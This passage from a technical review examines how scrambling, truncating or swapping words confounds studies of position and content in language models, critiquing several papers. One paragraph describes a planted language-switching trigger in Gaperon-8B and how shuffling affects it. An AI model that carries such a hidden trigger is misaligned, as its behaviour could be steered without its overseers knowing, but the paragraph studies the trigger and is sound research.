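O'Connor and Andreas write in their abstract that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything but nouns each remove less than 15 per cent of the usable information. But in their detailed results, keeping only the nouns removes 20 per cent at mid-range, and a full shuffle within each sentence removes 55 per cent at long range. The claim in the abstract therefore holds only for some combinations of method and distance.

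### When testing without retraining disagrees

For comparison, O'Connor and Andreas applied the same changes only at test time. They trained another model on ordinary text, randomly replacing its older context with padding so that it would encounter missing context during training. They then tested it on the scrambled and thinned-out contexts.

At mid-range, shuffling words within blocks of three, or shuffling such blocks within a sentence, did little harm whether or not the model had been retrained on scrambled text. Retraining mattered much more when words were deleted. Keeping only nouns and verbs raised the loss slightly after retraining, but considerably when the model had never seen such text. The retrained models show that a transformer can predict nearly as well without the function words in distant text, although the second result alone might suggest that those words carry a lot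 of information.

Whether to retrain the model on the altered text or only test it depends on the purpose. Retraining shows how much useful information a model with a given architecture, size and training data can get from the text, which matters to someone who wants to compress old context for a new model. To learn how an existing model such as Llama 3 uses its context, it is better to test without retraining, though the unfamiliar input may inflate the measured harm.

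A model retrained on shuffled text may learn methods that the original model never uses, such as working out the likely order from the words alone. Its loss would then be weak evidence about the original model. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs with a small model, and nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model once for every way of shuffling a text.

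Rahimi and colleagues ask how existing models distribute importance, so they were right to test without retraining. A GPT-2 trained on shuffled stories could have a different importance profile for reasons unrelated to how the original model processes a story.

### Cutting off older words or shuffling them

Cutting off older text is a simpler way to measure its value than shuffling it. *Learning from Context* (Wald, 2026) compares the two methods in a side test, though the paper is mainly about a new way of generating text. GPT-2-large scores a target after reading the full context, only the last few tokens, or the full context with its older words shuffled. In Wald's invented example, the target is "oven" and the recent words are "put it in the". If "oven" has a probability of 20 per cent after the full context, 5 per cent after the recent words alone and 10 per cent with the older words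 shuffled, then its log-probability is 1.39 nats higher with the full context than with cutting, and 0.69 nats higher than with shuffling.

The actual results for 100 real news texts are below.

| Recent tokens kept | Gain over cutting (nats) | Gain over shuffling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.77 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 5.51 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 4.83 | 0.17 |

With four recent tokens kept, the correct order of the older words made the target about 2.1 times as probable on average. With 16 kept, the factor was about 1.2. These values are plausible and agree with the earlier finding that order matters most within a sentence. Distance may not explain the entire decline, though. Wald worked within single sentences, so keeping 16 tokens often leaves few older words to shuffle, and the set of targets also changes slightly between rows.

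The gains over cutting are too large to be a measure of information. A gain of 5.77 nats means the target was about 320 times as probable with the full context as with the cut one. If GPT-2-large had a loss of 3 nats with the full context, cutting would raise it to nearly 9, while guessing at random among its 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The 25 per cent rise in perplexity that Khandelwal and colleagues found with 13 tokens is only 0.22 nats. Their model and texts were different, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold gap.

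A more likely cause is the way Wald cut the text. The remaining tokens kept their original position numbers, so the first token GPT-2-large read might have been numbered 20. GPT-2 uses absolute position encoding and normally starts from the first position, where its attention sink also tends to form. Wald's shuffle, by contrast, left the first word in place. Wald warns that gains over cutting can reflect these boundary and position effects, which shuffling avoids because it preserves the text's length.

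Wald's machine-generated texts support this explanation. One generator produced such poor text that two AI judges found none of its 300 texts both reasonably clear and consistent. Shuffling the older words of these texts slightly improved GPT-2-large's predictions, by 0.09 nats with four tokens kept, so the original order of those words did not help the model. Removing the same words still worsened predictions by 3.35 nats. Repeated words and a shared topic could explain part of this effect, but probably not most of it. Studies that use truncation should renumber the positions, or train the model on short contexts as O'Connor and Andreas did.

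*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) applies the distance-by-distance approach to two language models, neither of them fine-tuned for the study. The target is a passage of 30 tokens from the middle of a document. The model receives 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 of the tokens before it, in their original order or shuffled. The value per token at each distance is

$$m_d = \frac{\text{ppl}_{c_{i-1}} - \text{ppl}_{c_i}}{c_i - c_{i-1}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{c_{i-1}\,c_i}$$

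where $\text{ppl}_{c_i}$ is the target's perplexity with $c_i$ tokens of context. If perplexity fell from 20.0 with 64 tokens to 18.4 with 128, each added token would be worth 1.6 / 64 = 0.025, and this value would count for a distance of about 91 tokens.

For intact text, this is a sensible measure of how quickly context loses its value. The shuffled curve is harder to interpret because the shuffle covers the whole context, including the tokens next to the target. When the context grows from 64 to 128 tokens, about half of the 64 added tokens land in the 64 positions nearest the target, so their effect can't be assigned to a distance of 91 tokens. To measure how much word order matters at that distance, the researchers would have to keep the nearest 64 tokens in place and shuffle only the added ones, as Khandelwal and colleagues did.

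### Scrambling the start, middle or end

Another way to study position is to scramble the same number of tokens in different parts of a text. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOL* to check whether measures of text quality give equal weight to all parts of a text. They took two sets of 5,000 texts, cut to at most 256 tokens, and altered ten tokens in each text of one set. Then they compared the sets using the vectors GPT-2-large computes at the final token. Their measure projects the vectors onto many random directions and compares how the two sets are spread along each. On this measure, two sets of unaltered texts scored 0.97.

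| Location of the ten altered tokens | Random replacement | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| Middle | 3.75 | 2.65 |
| End | 23.92 | 23.56 |

With the baseline of 0.97 subtracted, replacement has 14.5 times as much effect at the end of the context as at the start, and shuffling has 8.9 times as much. This looks like a very strong recency effect. Shuffling also shows a hint of primacy, since it has a larger effect at the start than in the middle, but replacement has a larger effect in the middle than at the start.

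The measure is a distance between sets of vectors, not a prediction loss, although the model computes its next prediction from the final vector. A more serious limitation is that the last ten tokens include the final token. Shuffling them puts a different token last nine times out of ten, and the vectors being compared then belong to different tokens. So the result can't show how much of the effect comes from the other nine tokens. A fairer test of recency would leave the last few tokens intact and alter the ten before them.

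In the same paper, however, Kornhardt and colleagues found that GPT-2-large was more sensitive to shuffling near the start of a text than near the end when they used the vectors at all positions instead of only the last. Shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5 per cent of each text raised the score from 0.224 to 0.340, while doing the same in the last 5 per cent raised it only to 0.226. Two newer causal models, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed the same imbalance. The causal mask explains this, because an altered token near the start can affect the vectors at nearly every later position, whereas one near the end can affect only a few.

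Dream-7B has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text, and it was about equally sensitive to replacements near the start and near the end. Kornhardt and colleagues also gave OLMo-2-1B each text twice in a row and measured only the second copy, where every token can attend to a complete first copy. With a single copy, replacing tokens near the start raised the score by 88 per cent and replacing them near the end raised it by 4 per cent. With two copies, the increases were 59 and 118 per cent, so the model became more sensitive to the end than to the start.

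## What else changes when text is scrambled?

An ideal scrambled control would remove the influence of each word's content and change nothing else, but no existing method does this. A shuffle puts a new word next to the target, breaks up the grammar and produces text unlike the model's training data, yet it can leave much of the meaning in place. These side effects can make a position effect look larger or smaller than it is. Some are a problem for Rahimi and colleagues' finding that natural and shuffled text have near-identical profiles, while others hardly affect it.

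### Grammar and neighbouring words

A full shuffle destroys both a sentence's grammar and its adjacent word pairs. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng compared full shuffling with milder changes in five languages. They blanked out one content word per sentence and had two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, fill the gap using the words on both sides. One milder change shuffled only the content words and left function words such as "the" and "of" in place. Another swapped words with their grammatical dependents, for example a verb with its object.

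The table gives the percentage of gaps that XLM-R filled correctly. The numbers in brackets are the percentage of words that changed position.

| Language | Intact | Content words shuffled | Words swapped with dependents | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 16.6 (16) | 7.9 (46) | 0.6 (91) |
| German | 33.8 | 19.5 (17) | 16.8 (34) | 1.3 (91) |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 17.5 (20) | 10.0 (45) | 1.3 (95) |
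| Russian | 29.3 | 14.7 (27) | 7.8 (57) | 1.3 (94) |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 15.0 (27) | 11.0 (48) | 2.5 (95) |

Shuffling only the content words lowered the model's accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle, but it also moved far fewer words, so the smaller loss can't be credited only to function words staying in place. In English, the content-word shuffle moved 16 per cent of the words and lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, while the full shuffle moved 91 per cent and lowered it by 29.7 points. The content-word shuffle therefore did more harm per word moved, although the comparison is a little unfair because accuracy can't fall below zero.

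The comparison between languages has the same problem. The swaps moved 46 per cent of the words in English but only 34 per cent in German, which may partly explain why they hurt the model's predictions less in German. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because German's inflections and function words help the model, which may also be true.

In this design, scrambling also causes losses by moving the gap along with the other words. In "the scientist ___ the books yesterday", the gap can end up where "yesterday" was, and the model is then likely to predict a time expression when the right answer is still "analyzed". This part of the loss doesn't occur in next-word prediction, because the target always follows the context.

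A researcher who ignores these differences will tend to attribute too much of the change to whatever the scramble was meant to remove. If the recency effect shrank after a full shuffle, for example, the cause might be lost meaning or just a few broken pairs like "of the". A fairer comparison would move the same number of words in each condition. Researchers can at least report how strong each shuffle was, as Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They cut texts of 1,024 tokens into blocks, shuffled the blocks and compared the shuffled texts with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short sequences that two texts share. The score was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of four and 0.03 with single tokens.

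### A new word next to the target

The word just before the target is usually the most useful for predicting it. Shuffling puts a different word there, so the model predicts a word likely to follow that one instead.

In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) tested how well GPT-2 predicts the next token without information about the order of the last few. They gave it every possible order of those tokens and averaged its predictions. After "Our Father, who art in Heaven, hallowed be thy", the most likely next token is "name". It stays the most likely when they shuffle the last two or three tokens, but when they shuffle the last four, "lowed" becomes the most likely.

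This happens because GPT-2 splits "hallowed" into two tokens, and the last four tokens include both. In 6 of the 24 possible orders, the first piece of "hallowed" comes last, which makes "lowed" a very likely next token. In the other 18, the model spreads its probability over many words. To use invented numbers, if "lowed" had a probability of 80 per cent in the six orders and zero in the rest, its average would be 20 per cent, which could easily be higher than the average for "name".

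Shuffling the text replaces the old tie between the last token and the prediction with a new one. This new tie can be mistaken for a position effect if the researcher measures influence on the model's top choice. Measuring influence on the word that actually came next has the opposite drawback, because the shuffle breaks that word's tie to its old neighbour and so shrinks the measured recency effect.

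Shuffling even a few tokens makes prediction much less accurate. On a sample of web text, GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 38.1 per cent of the time when given 50 tokens of context. Accuracy fell to 31.3 per cent when the last two of those tokens were in random order, to 21.8 per cent when the last four were, and to 14.3 per cent when the last seven were. The drop per added token shrank as the shuffle grew, as we would expect if the nearest words matter most.

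One remedy is to treat the last word separately. In "My brother needed the money, so he sold his chess", with the target "board", a researcher could keep "chess" in place and shuffle the nine words before it. In a second version, the researcher could keep those nine words in order and replace "chess" with an unrelated word. The difference between the original and the second version estimates how much of the last position's influence comes from the link between "chess" and "board".

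### Matched word types, different vocabulary

Jabberwocky text keeps the grammar of the original by replacing each content word with another of the same type, but this can change the vocabulary in ways that are easy to overlook. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, used this method in a study of brain scans, not of next-word prediction. They tried to predict two people's brain responses to thousands of photographs from written descriptions of the photographs. The replacement words came from the whole collection of descriptions, in proportion to how common each word was there. A caption about a black dog running under a blue sky might become one about a silver table jumping under a green sea.

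They then counted the texts that contained a word for a person, such as "man" or "girl":

| Type of description | Intact (%) | Scrambled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One caption | 33 | 28 |
| Four captions of the same photograph | 44 | 70 |
| One long spoken description | 47 | 51 |

The scramble mainly changed how person words cluster, so the jump in the middle row is not a sign that they became more common overall. In the intact texts, four captions of the same photograph tend to be alike, so either most of them mention a person or none do. The replacements are independent of each other, so if each scrambled caption has a 28 per cent chance of containing a person word, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.72⁴, or 73 per cent, which is close to the 70 per cent in the table.

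The clustering of repeated words strongly affects a language model's predictions, because models copy words that have already appeared. An article about chess repeats the word "chess", but if a program replaces each occurrence separately, the repetition disappears. That alone could reduce the influence of distant words. Plain shuffling causes a similar problem within short windows. Shuffling "Pie Man" keeps its word counts but spreads a name that occurs six times in one scene over the whole story, so the name will rarely appear twice in the same ten words.

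The direction of this bias depends on the text. A scramble that removes repetition makes content look more important than the meanings of the individual words justify, while one that scatters common words over every text can add content that wasn't there. The easiest fix is to give each word one substitute and use it throughout the text, so that every "chess" becomes "garden". Researchers should also compare vocabulary both within individual texts and across the whole collection.

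Nadolskis and colleagues also ran the captions through the same software without replacing any words, to check whether taking a text apart and reassembling it had an effect. This changed their measure by at most 0.00012.

Their main comparison, between captions and long descriptions, shows why it is risky to treat what survives a scramble as a separate component. In brain areas that respond to faces, the difference between the two kinds of text was at least as large after scrambling as before, and in areas that respond to places, it changed sign. The number of determiners, such as "a" and "the", predicted some of the response in those areas, and the scramble had left every determiner in place. The researchers decline to call what remains "form" and what is lost "content", and the same caution applies to subtracting one importance profile from another.

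### Shuffling words or shuffling tokens

The choice between whole words and subword tokens has misled researchers before. An earlier group trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on sentences with shuffled words. These models did almost as well as the ordinary one on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, which seemed to show that word order hardly matters.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, checked whether these models had learned anything about word order. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words in an intact sentence came first, given the model's vectors for those words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 82 per cent of the time for the ordinary model, 66 per cent for the model trained on shuffled words, and 50 per cent, which is chance, for a model without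 any position information.

Some order had therefore survived in the shuffled training text, and the researchers identify three sources:

- The earlier group had shuffled the words before the tokenizer split them. The pieces of a word like "neighbour" stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn that adjacent positions matter.
- Short sentences keep more of their original pairs by accident, on average 20 per cent in a sentence of five different words and 4 per cent in one of 25.
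- Sentence length is related to vocabulary. "Thank", for example, often appears in short formulas such as "thank you", so it tends to be close to the start or end of a sentence.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models and looked for regular patterns in how the models represented position. Shuffling the tokens after the text had been split into them weakened these patterns but didn't remove them. The patterns disappeared only when the researchers shuffled tokens across the whole collection of sentences, which also breaks the link between vocabulary and sentence length.

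These hidden cues are mainly a problem for training on shuffled text. GPT-2 and Llama learned about position from ordinary text before they were tested on scrambled stories. But the difference between words and tokens also matters at test time, as Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger in it during training. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French.

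The trigger has three words of three tokens each. In the original order, it worked 98.9 per cent of the time. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 69.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens instead of the words, only 12 per cent of the prompts made the model favour French words over English ones, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. The two tests use slightly different measures of success, but that can't explain such a large gap.

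Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the early layers first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in order. The model then adds the three words together at the last position, and their order doesn't affect the sum. Randomly shuffling the nine tokens keeps all three words whole in only 6 of 362,880 cases, so the model almost always fails to assemble the words.

Shuffling only the words would suggest that order barely matters to the trigger, while shuffling only the tokens would suggest that it is essential. For position profiles, word shuffling keeps the tokens within each word in order, so an effect of neighbouring tokens can be mistaken for an effect of position. Token shuffling breaks words apart, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for sensitivity to word order. Researchers can avoid the problem by using texts in which every word is a single token, because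 the two shuffles are then the same. Otherwise, they should run both. This confound is probably small for Rahimi and colleagues, because "Pie Man" is a spoken story with mostly everyday vocabulary.

### How much meaning survives

Every reordering keeps the vocabulary and therefore most of the topic. The original order can often be recovered too. When Whitammer and colleagues used GPT-2 to score all 5,040 orders of the last seven tokens, the true order was the most probable one 83 per cent of the time. They also averaged the model's predictions across the orders. Accuracy was 14.3 per cent when all orders had equal weight and 36.3 per cent when more probable orders had more weight, close to the 38.1 per cent with the real order.

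So a shuffled context can contain nearly all the information in the original. However, GPT-2 could use that information only after a search through thousands of orders. The drop to 14.3 per cent suggests that the model doesn't do anything equivalent when it reads the tokens in a random order.

A whole sentence has too many possible word orders to try them all. The researchers wrote a program that cuts a sentence into pieces, rearranges them and keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. They then tested BERT on sentences that the program had put back in order. On the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT scored 90.7 per cent with intact text, 74.8 with random order and 86.4 with the reconstructed order.

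Whitammer and colleagues conclude that word order adds surprisingly little information in English. That seems right for typical sentences, but the program puts words in their usual order, even when the writer meant something unusual. It turned a sentence praising a much-needed paper into "This paper fills a much-needed gap in the literature", which literally means that the gap was needed.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, offer a way to measure how redundant the order of a given sentence is. They trained a model to restore shuffled sentences and computed

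$$\mathrm{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the original sentence, $t$ is the shuffled version, $p(s)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the sentence, and $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability the restoring model assigns to it given the shuffled version. If a sentence has a probability of one in a million on its own and one in two given its shuffled words, the score is about 19 bits. A high score means the words largely determine their order.

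As a check, the restoring model was tested on two kinds of simple sentences. It restored 94.8 per cent of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing. It restored 50.6 per cent of sentences like "Sam beats John", about what guessing the order of the two names would achieve.

They then compared the scores with RoBERTa's behaviour on seven tasks. The higher the score, the more often RoBERTa gave the same answer for the shuffled and the intact sentence. The overall effect is less certain than they suggest, because its estimated range, from −0.09 to 3.67, just includes zero. The effect also varied a lot by task. Word order hardly mattered for judging whether a film review is positive, but it did matter for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

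Models cannot always restore the original order of scrambled text, particularly when the material is unusual. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang and He, 2026) asked twelve models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has only one correct order. Without examples, the models often succeeded less than 35 per cent of the time. This is well above the 4 per cent expected from guessing among 24 orders, and newer models may do better. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), a model trained to restore fully shuffled text produced fluent sentences from one collection of books, but almost none of them matched the originals.

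An effect that persists after a shuffle can be mistaken for an effect of word position, when it may persist because the model still has most of the meaning. The risk depends on how far the words have moved. Whitammer and colleagues shuffled tokens that had stood next to each other, so there was an original order to recover. Rahimi and colleagues shuffled an entire story, so their ten-word windows keep only its vocabulary, with no original sentence to recover. That vocabulary is unlikely to explain the result, because the seven other natural texts gave nearly the same profiles.

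Studies that shuffle words within sentences can benefit from a more precise edit. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) swapped subjects and objects, which turns "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". The new sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer means what those words usually mean together. The researchers trained classifiers on the vectors of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects. In the early layers, the classifiers relied mostly on the word itself, so they tended to label "chef" a subject wherever it appeared. In the later layers, they classified the same words correctly in both versions.

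Most natural sentences have typical subjects and objects, and the classifiers did well on these at every layer. Averaging over all sentences would therefore have hidden the role of word order.

A swap also changes the positions of the two nouns, so the classifiers might have learned only that early nouns are subjects. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by shuffling sentences without moving any word more than two places. Early nouns mostly stayed early, yet classifiers trained and tested on this text did no better than chance with untypical nouns, so rough position is not enough. A passive sentence would be a good further test, because "The onion was chopped by the chef" moves both nouns but keeps their roles.

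### Unfamiliar text

A shuffled story is unusual from the first few words, and a model may process it differently from the text it was trained on. If it does, the comparison with natural text measures both the effect of what the shuffling removed and the effect of unusual input on the model.

There is good evidence that the internal states do change. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) gave five models thousands of 20-token passages and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at the final token, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. With natural text, the dimension rose to a clear peak, which in most of the models was between about layers 7 and 20 of 32. With shuffled text, it stayed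 low in every layer. Untrained models also lack this peak, so Cheng and colleagues see it as a sign that the model is processing language.

Viswanathan and colleagues found instead that shuffling raised the dimension, and that finer shuffling raised it more. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the vectors of the final tokens of many passages, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared the vectors of all 1,024 tokens within one text. Shuffling seems to make the vectors within a single text vary in more ways and the final vectors of different texts vary in fewer.

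Both groups tested Llama-3-8B, as did Rahimi and colleagues. So in the same model, shuffling barely changed the importance profile but considerably changed the internal states. The profile may reflect something that is the same for both kinds of text, or it may be too coarse to show the change.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined how scrambling affects the agreement between 16 models about which sentences are similar. They measured the distances between the vectors of 750 sentences in one model and correlated them with the distances in another. The correlation was 0.47 when both models were given intact sentences. It was 0.44 when the second model's distances were measured from intact sentences to paraphrases, and 0.22 when they were measured from intact sentences to scrambled ones. Part of this drop must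 come from lost meaning, so it doesn't directly measure unfamiliarity.

Another test is closer to a control, because both models read the same strange text. The correlation between the models was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with made-up content words and 0.31 for lists of made-up words, all lower than for natural sentences. The models still agreed to a fair extent, which suggests that their responses to strange text are not just noise.

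The damage from scrambling was small in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network. The small early effect is not a good reason to dismiss the early-layer profiles of Rahimi and colleagues, which are their best evidence. Early layers mostly register which words are present and not their order, but layer conductance depends on how the early vectors affect the output through all the later layers. If those later layers used the positions very differently in shuffled text, the early profile should change too.

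The results can also depend heavily on how a researcher damages the input. In the trigger study, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vectors of the Latin words with either random noise or the vectors of common words such as "the". Restoring the correct vector at the last position in layer 3 then brought back 1 per cent of the switch to French with noise and 47 per cent with common words. From layer 7 on, the two methods gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. Noise had disrupted the model so badly that in six of ten test cases it produced repeated characters, code or other nonsense. If they had used only noise, the researchers would have concluded that layer 3 contributes almost nothing.

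Retraining a model on scrambled text removes the unfamiliarity, but it also produces a different model. Increasing the scrambling in small steps takes less computation. If a position effect changes gradually as scrambling breaks more pairs, lost content is a plausible cause. A sudden change after the mildest shuffle would suggest that the strange input is responsible. Researchers can also use text that is unusual but grammatical, like the swapped sentences, which Papadimitriou and colleagues prefer to Jabberwocky text for this reason.

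A researcher could also test whether the model still uses word order in scrambled text by repeating a stretch of shuffled words and checking whether the model continues the copy correctly. Models can often do this even with random tokens, so strange text doesn't generally stop them from using order.

### Two ways to misread the result

A hypothetical example shows how these confounds distort a conclusion. Suppose the last position in a natural text has 40 points more influence than an average position. The position accounts for 25 of these points and the word there for 15, and the two effects are additive. The researcher shuffles the text to remove the word's 15 points and keep the position's 25.

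If 12 of the 15 points due to content survive scrambling, perhaps because the model's prediction adapts to whatever word comes last, the scrambled text shows an effect of 37 points. The researcher then attributes nearly the whole effect to position, even though 12 of those points come from content.

Now suppose that the shuffle removes all the content, but the strange text also disrupts the model's use of position, reducing position's contribution from 25 points to 10. The researcher measures 10 points on the scrambled text and attributes the missing 30 to content, which actually contributed only 15.

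The errors can also cancel. A model that can't interpret the earlier words might rely more on the latest position, raising the position part from 25 to 28 points. If content still contributes 12 points, the total is again 40, and the profile looks the same even though both parts have changed.

Rahimi and colleagues found almost no change when the text was scrambled, assuming the profiles are as similar as their correlations suggest. Their main risk is therefore mistaking the effects of surviving content for effects of position. The models are unlikely to have recovered the original sentences, because the whole story was shuffled. It is more plausible that their predictions adapted to the last word, which would matter mostly if the researchers scored the model's top choice. They could test this by computing the profiles once for the top choice and once for the word that actually comes next.

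## Which tests can separate position from content without scrambling?

Most side effects of scrambling arise because a shuffle moves many words at once. Researchers can instead replace one word, move one piece of text through an otherwise blank input, or widen the gap between two words. They can also leave the text unchanged and split the model's internal numbers into position and content parts. Each approach holds something fixed that a shuffle disturbs, but none separates position from content completely.

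### Swapping one word

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, changed a single word in a text and measured how far the effect spread. They used 600-word passages of ordinary English. To keep the edited text plausible, they used a separate language model to generate the five most probable substitutes for each word. They ran both versions through GPT-2 small and recorded how much each unit (a single number in a layer's vector) differed between them at every position after the changed word.

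Suppose "new" replaces "old" in *He sold his old chess board*. A unit has the value 0.8 at "old" and 0.3 at "new", a difference of 0.5. One word later, at "chess", its values in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.5, so the difference has shrunk to 0.1. Averaging over many swaps gives the unit's integration window, which is the influence of a word as a function of distance:

$$\theta[\Delta] = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\,\right|$$

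Here $a_i$ is the unit's value in text $i$, $a_i^{k*}$ is its value after a swap at word $k$, and $\Delta$ is the distance from the swapped word. There are $I$ texts with $K$ swaps each. Dividing by $\theta[0]$ makes every window start at 1.

The researchers compared several curves and found that a mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted best in every layer:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta] \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

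The exponential part loses the same proportion with each further word. The power-law part declines more and more slowly, so distant words keep some influence. The power law's share at distance zero, $c$, rose from a median of 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Both parts also declined more slowly in deeper layers. The median of $b$ fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6, and the median of $a$ fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12. The table shows the percentage of each part that remains at these medians.

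| Distance in words | Exponential, layer 2 | Exponential, layer 6 | Power law, layer 3 | Power law, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 50 | 49 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 31 |
| 99 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

In the final layer, the power law's long tail contributes 20 times as much to the whole window as the exponential does. The first LLaMA model also had longer windows in deeper layers, mainly because the power law's share grew.

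Deep layers have longer windows than early layers, which is compatible with the finding by Rahimi and colleagues that recency increases with depth. Their method, layer conductance, measures where information is at a given layer, whereas a word swap traces a unit's value back to the input word that changed it. If deep layers depended mainly on recent words, their windows should be short. Their longer windows are therefore good evidence that much of the rise in the recency fraction reflects information being gathered at the last position.

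Scrambling can also measure windows. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) shuffled the input of a biologically inspired network at several scales. Early layers responded differently only when the shuffling was very fine, while deep layers were also sensitive to coarse shuffling, up to a scale of 81 symbols. The trend is the same as with word swaps, although the network isn't a transformer.

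### Distance or sentence boundaries?

A word's influence might depend only on distance, or it might drop when a new sentence begins. Skrill and Norman-Haignere call the first pattern a position-yoked window and the second a structure-yoked window. To tell them apart, they joined five unrelated 12-word sentences, removed punctuation and capitals, and repeated the swaps. They also chose substitutes so that the average change in the swapped word's initial vector was the same at every position.

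One test compares the effects of two separate word swaps, one on the last word of the first sentence and the other on the first word of the second. Each effect is measured five words after the swap, in the second sentence. The distance is the same, but only the first effect has to cross a sentence boundary. If only distance mattered, the two effects would be equal on average.

The researchers' boundary score adds up such differences over a range of distances. Its median in GPT-2 rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The differences were close to zero away from the boundaries. The score rose similarly in LLaMA and RoBERTa, and in GPT-2 with sentences of 8 or 36 words or with noun phrases in place of sentences.

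Since the sentences were unrelated, the drop could have come from the change of subject. The researchers checked this with sentences in their natural paragraphs, where the drop was somewhat smaller but still clear. It was no larger between paragraphs than between sentences, though ChatGPT had written those paragraphs and the topic didn't always change.

In GPT-2's later layers, then, two words at the same distance can differ in influence because of the structure between them. Rahimi and colleagues' ten-word windows start and end anywhere in a sentence, so their average profile hides this effect. The brain may work differently, at least where it processes sound. *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, 2025) reports integration windows that depend on time rather than on the structure of speech.

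A word swap leaves every other word in place and keeps the text familiar. But in natural text, the words just after the swapped word are usually the most closely related to it. Replacing "chess" before "board" may change the vector at "board" greatly because the two words are related, and the distance-based average would include that change as an effect of nearness. The boundary test is less prone to this error because it compares changes at equal distances.

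### Longer distances and newer models

GPT-2, RoBERTa and the first LLaMA are all old models by now. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, uses a related method on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Two different prompts precede the same passage, which somebody wrote independently of both. Any difference between the model's vectors at the same point in the passage must therefore come from the prompts:

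$$\delta(t) = \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert$$

Here $h(t)$ and $h'(t)$ are a layer's vectors $t$ tokens after the end of each prompt. This design removes the main weakness of word swaps in natural text, because the start of the passage doesn't tend to be more closely related to the prompt than later parts are.

The difference shrinks with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a faster decline. Xiang estimated $\alpha$ from the part of the difference shared by eight passages. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. In both cases, about a fifth of the difference remains at ten times the distance. How much the content differs therefore affects the size of the difference but has little effect on how quickly it fades.

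How fast the difference between two prompts fades depends somewhat on the kind of difference. For paraphrases, $\alpha$ was 0.59, so about a quarter of the difference remains at ten times the distance. Before training, $\alpha$ was similar for all four kinds of prompt pair (0.33 to 0.37), so the link between content and fading developed during training.

The earlier study found no such fading in an untrained GPT-2. Its windows were flat apart from a peak at distance zero, and its boundary score was close to zero. The results probably differ because the context grew by different proportions as distance increased. If a model attends equally to all earlier tokens, each token's share of attention depends only on how many tokens there are. A word swapped 300 words into a text gets 1/300 of the attention at first and 1/400 a hundred words later, a small decline. Xiang put the prompts at the start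 and measured up to 1,024 tokens later. A 28-token prompt makes up 64 per cent of the context after 16 further tokens, but only 3 per cent after 1,024. Studies of distance therefore also need to control total context length.

Changes in the vectors may not affect the output. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) directly measures how token probabilities in poems shift when the prompts before them are framed differently. It models the effect between the 10th and 100th token as an exponential decline to a constant floor. Over such a short range, a slow power-law decline can look much the same, so a fitted floor would be weak evidence that the effect never disappears.

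### Moving one segment through a blank input

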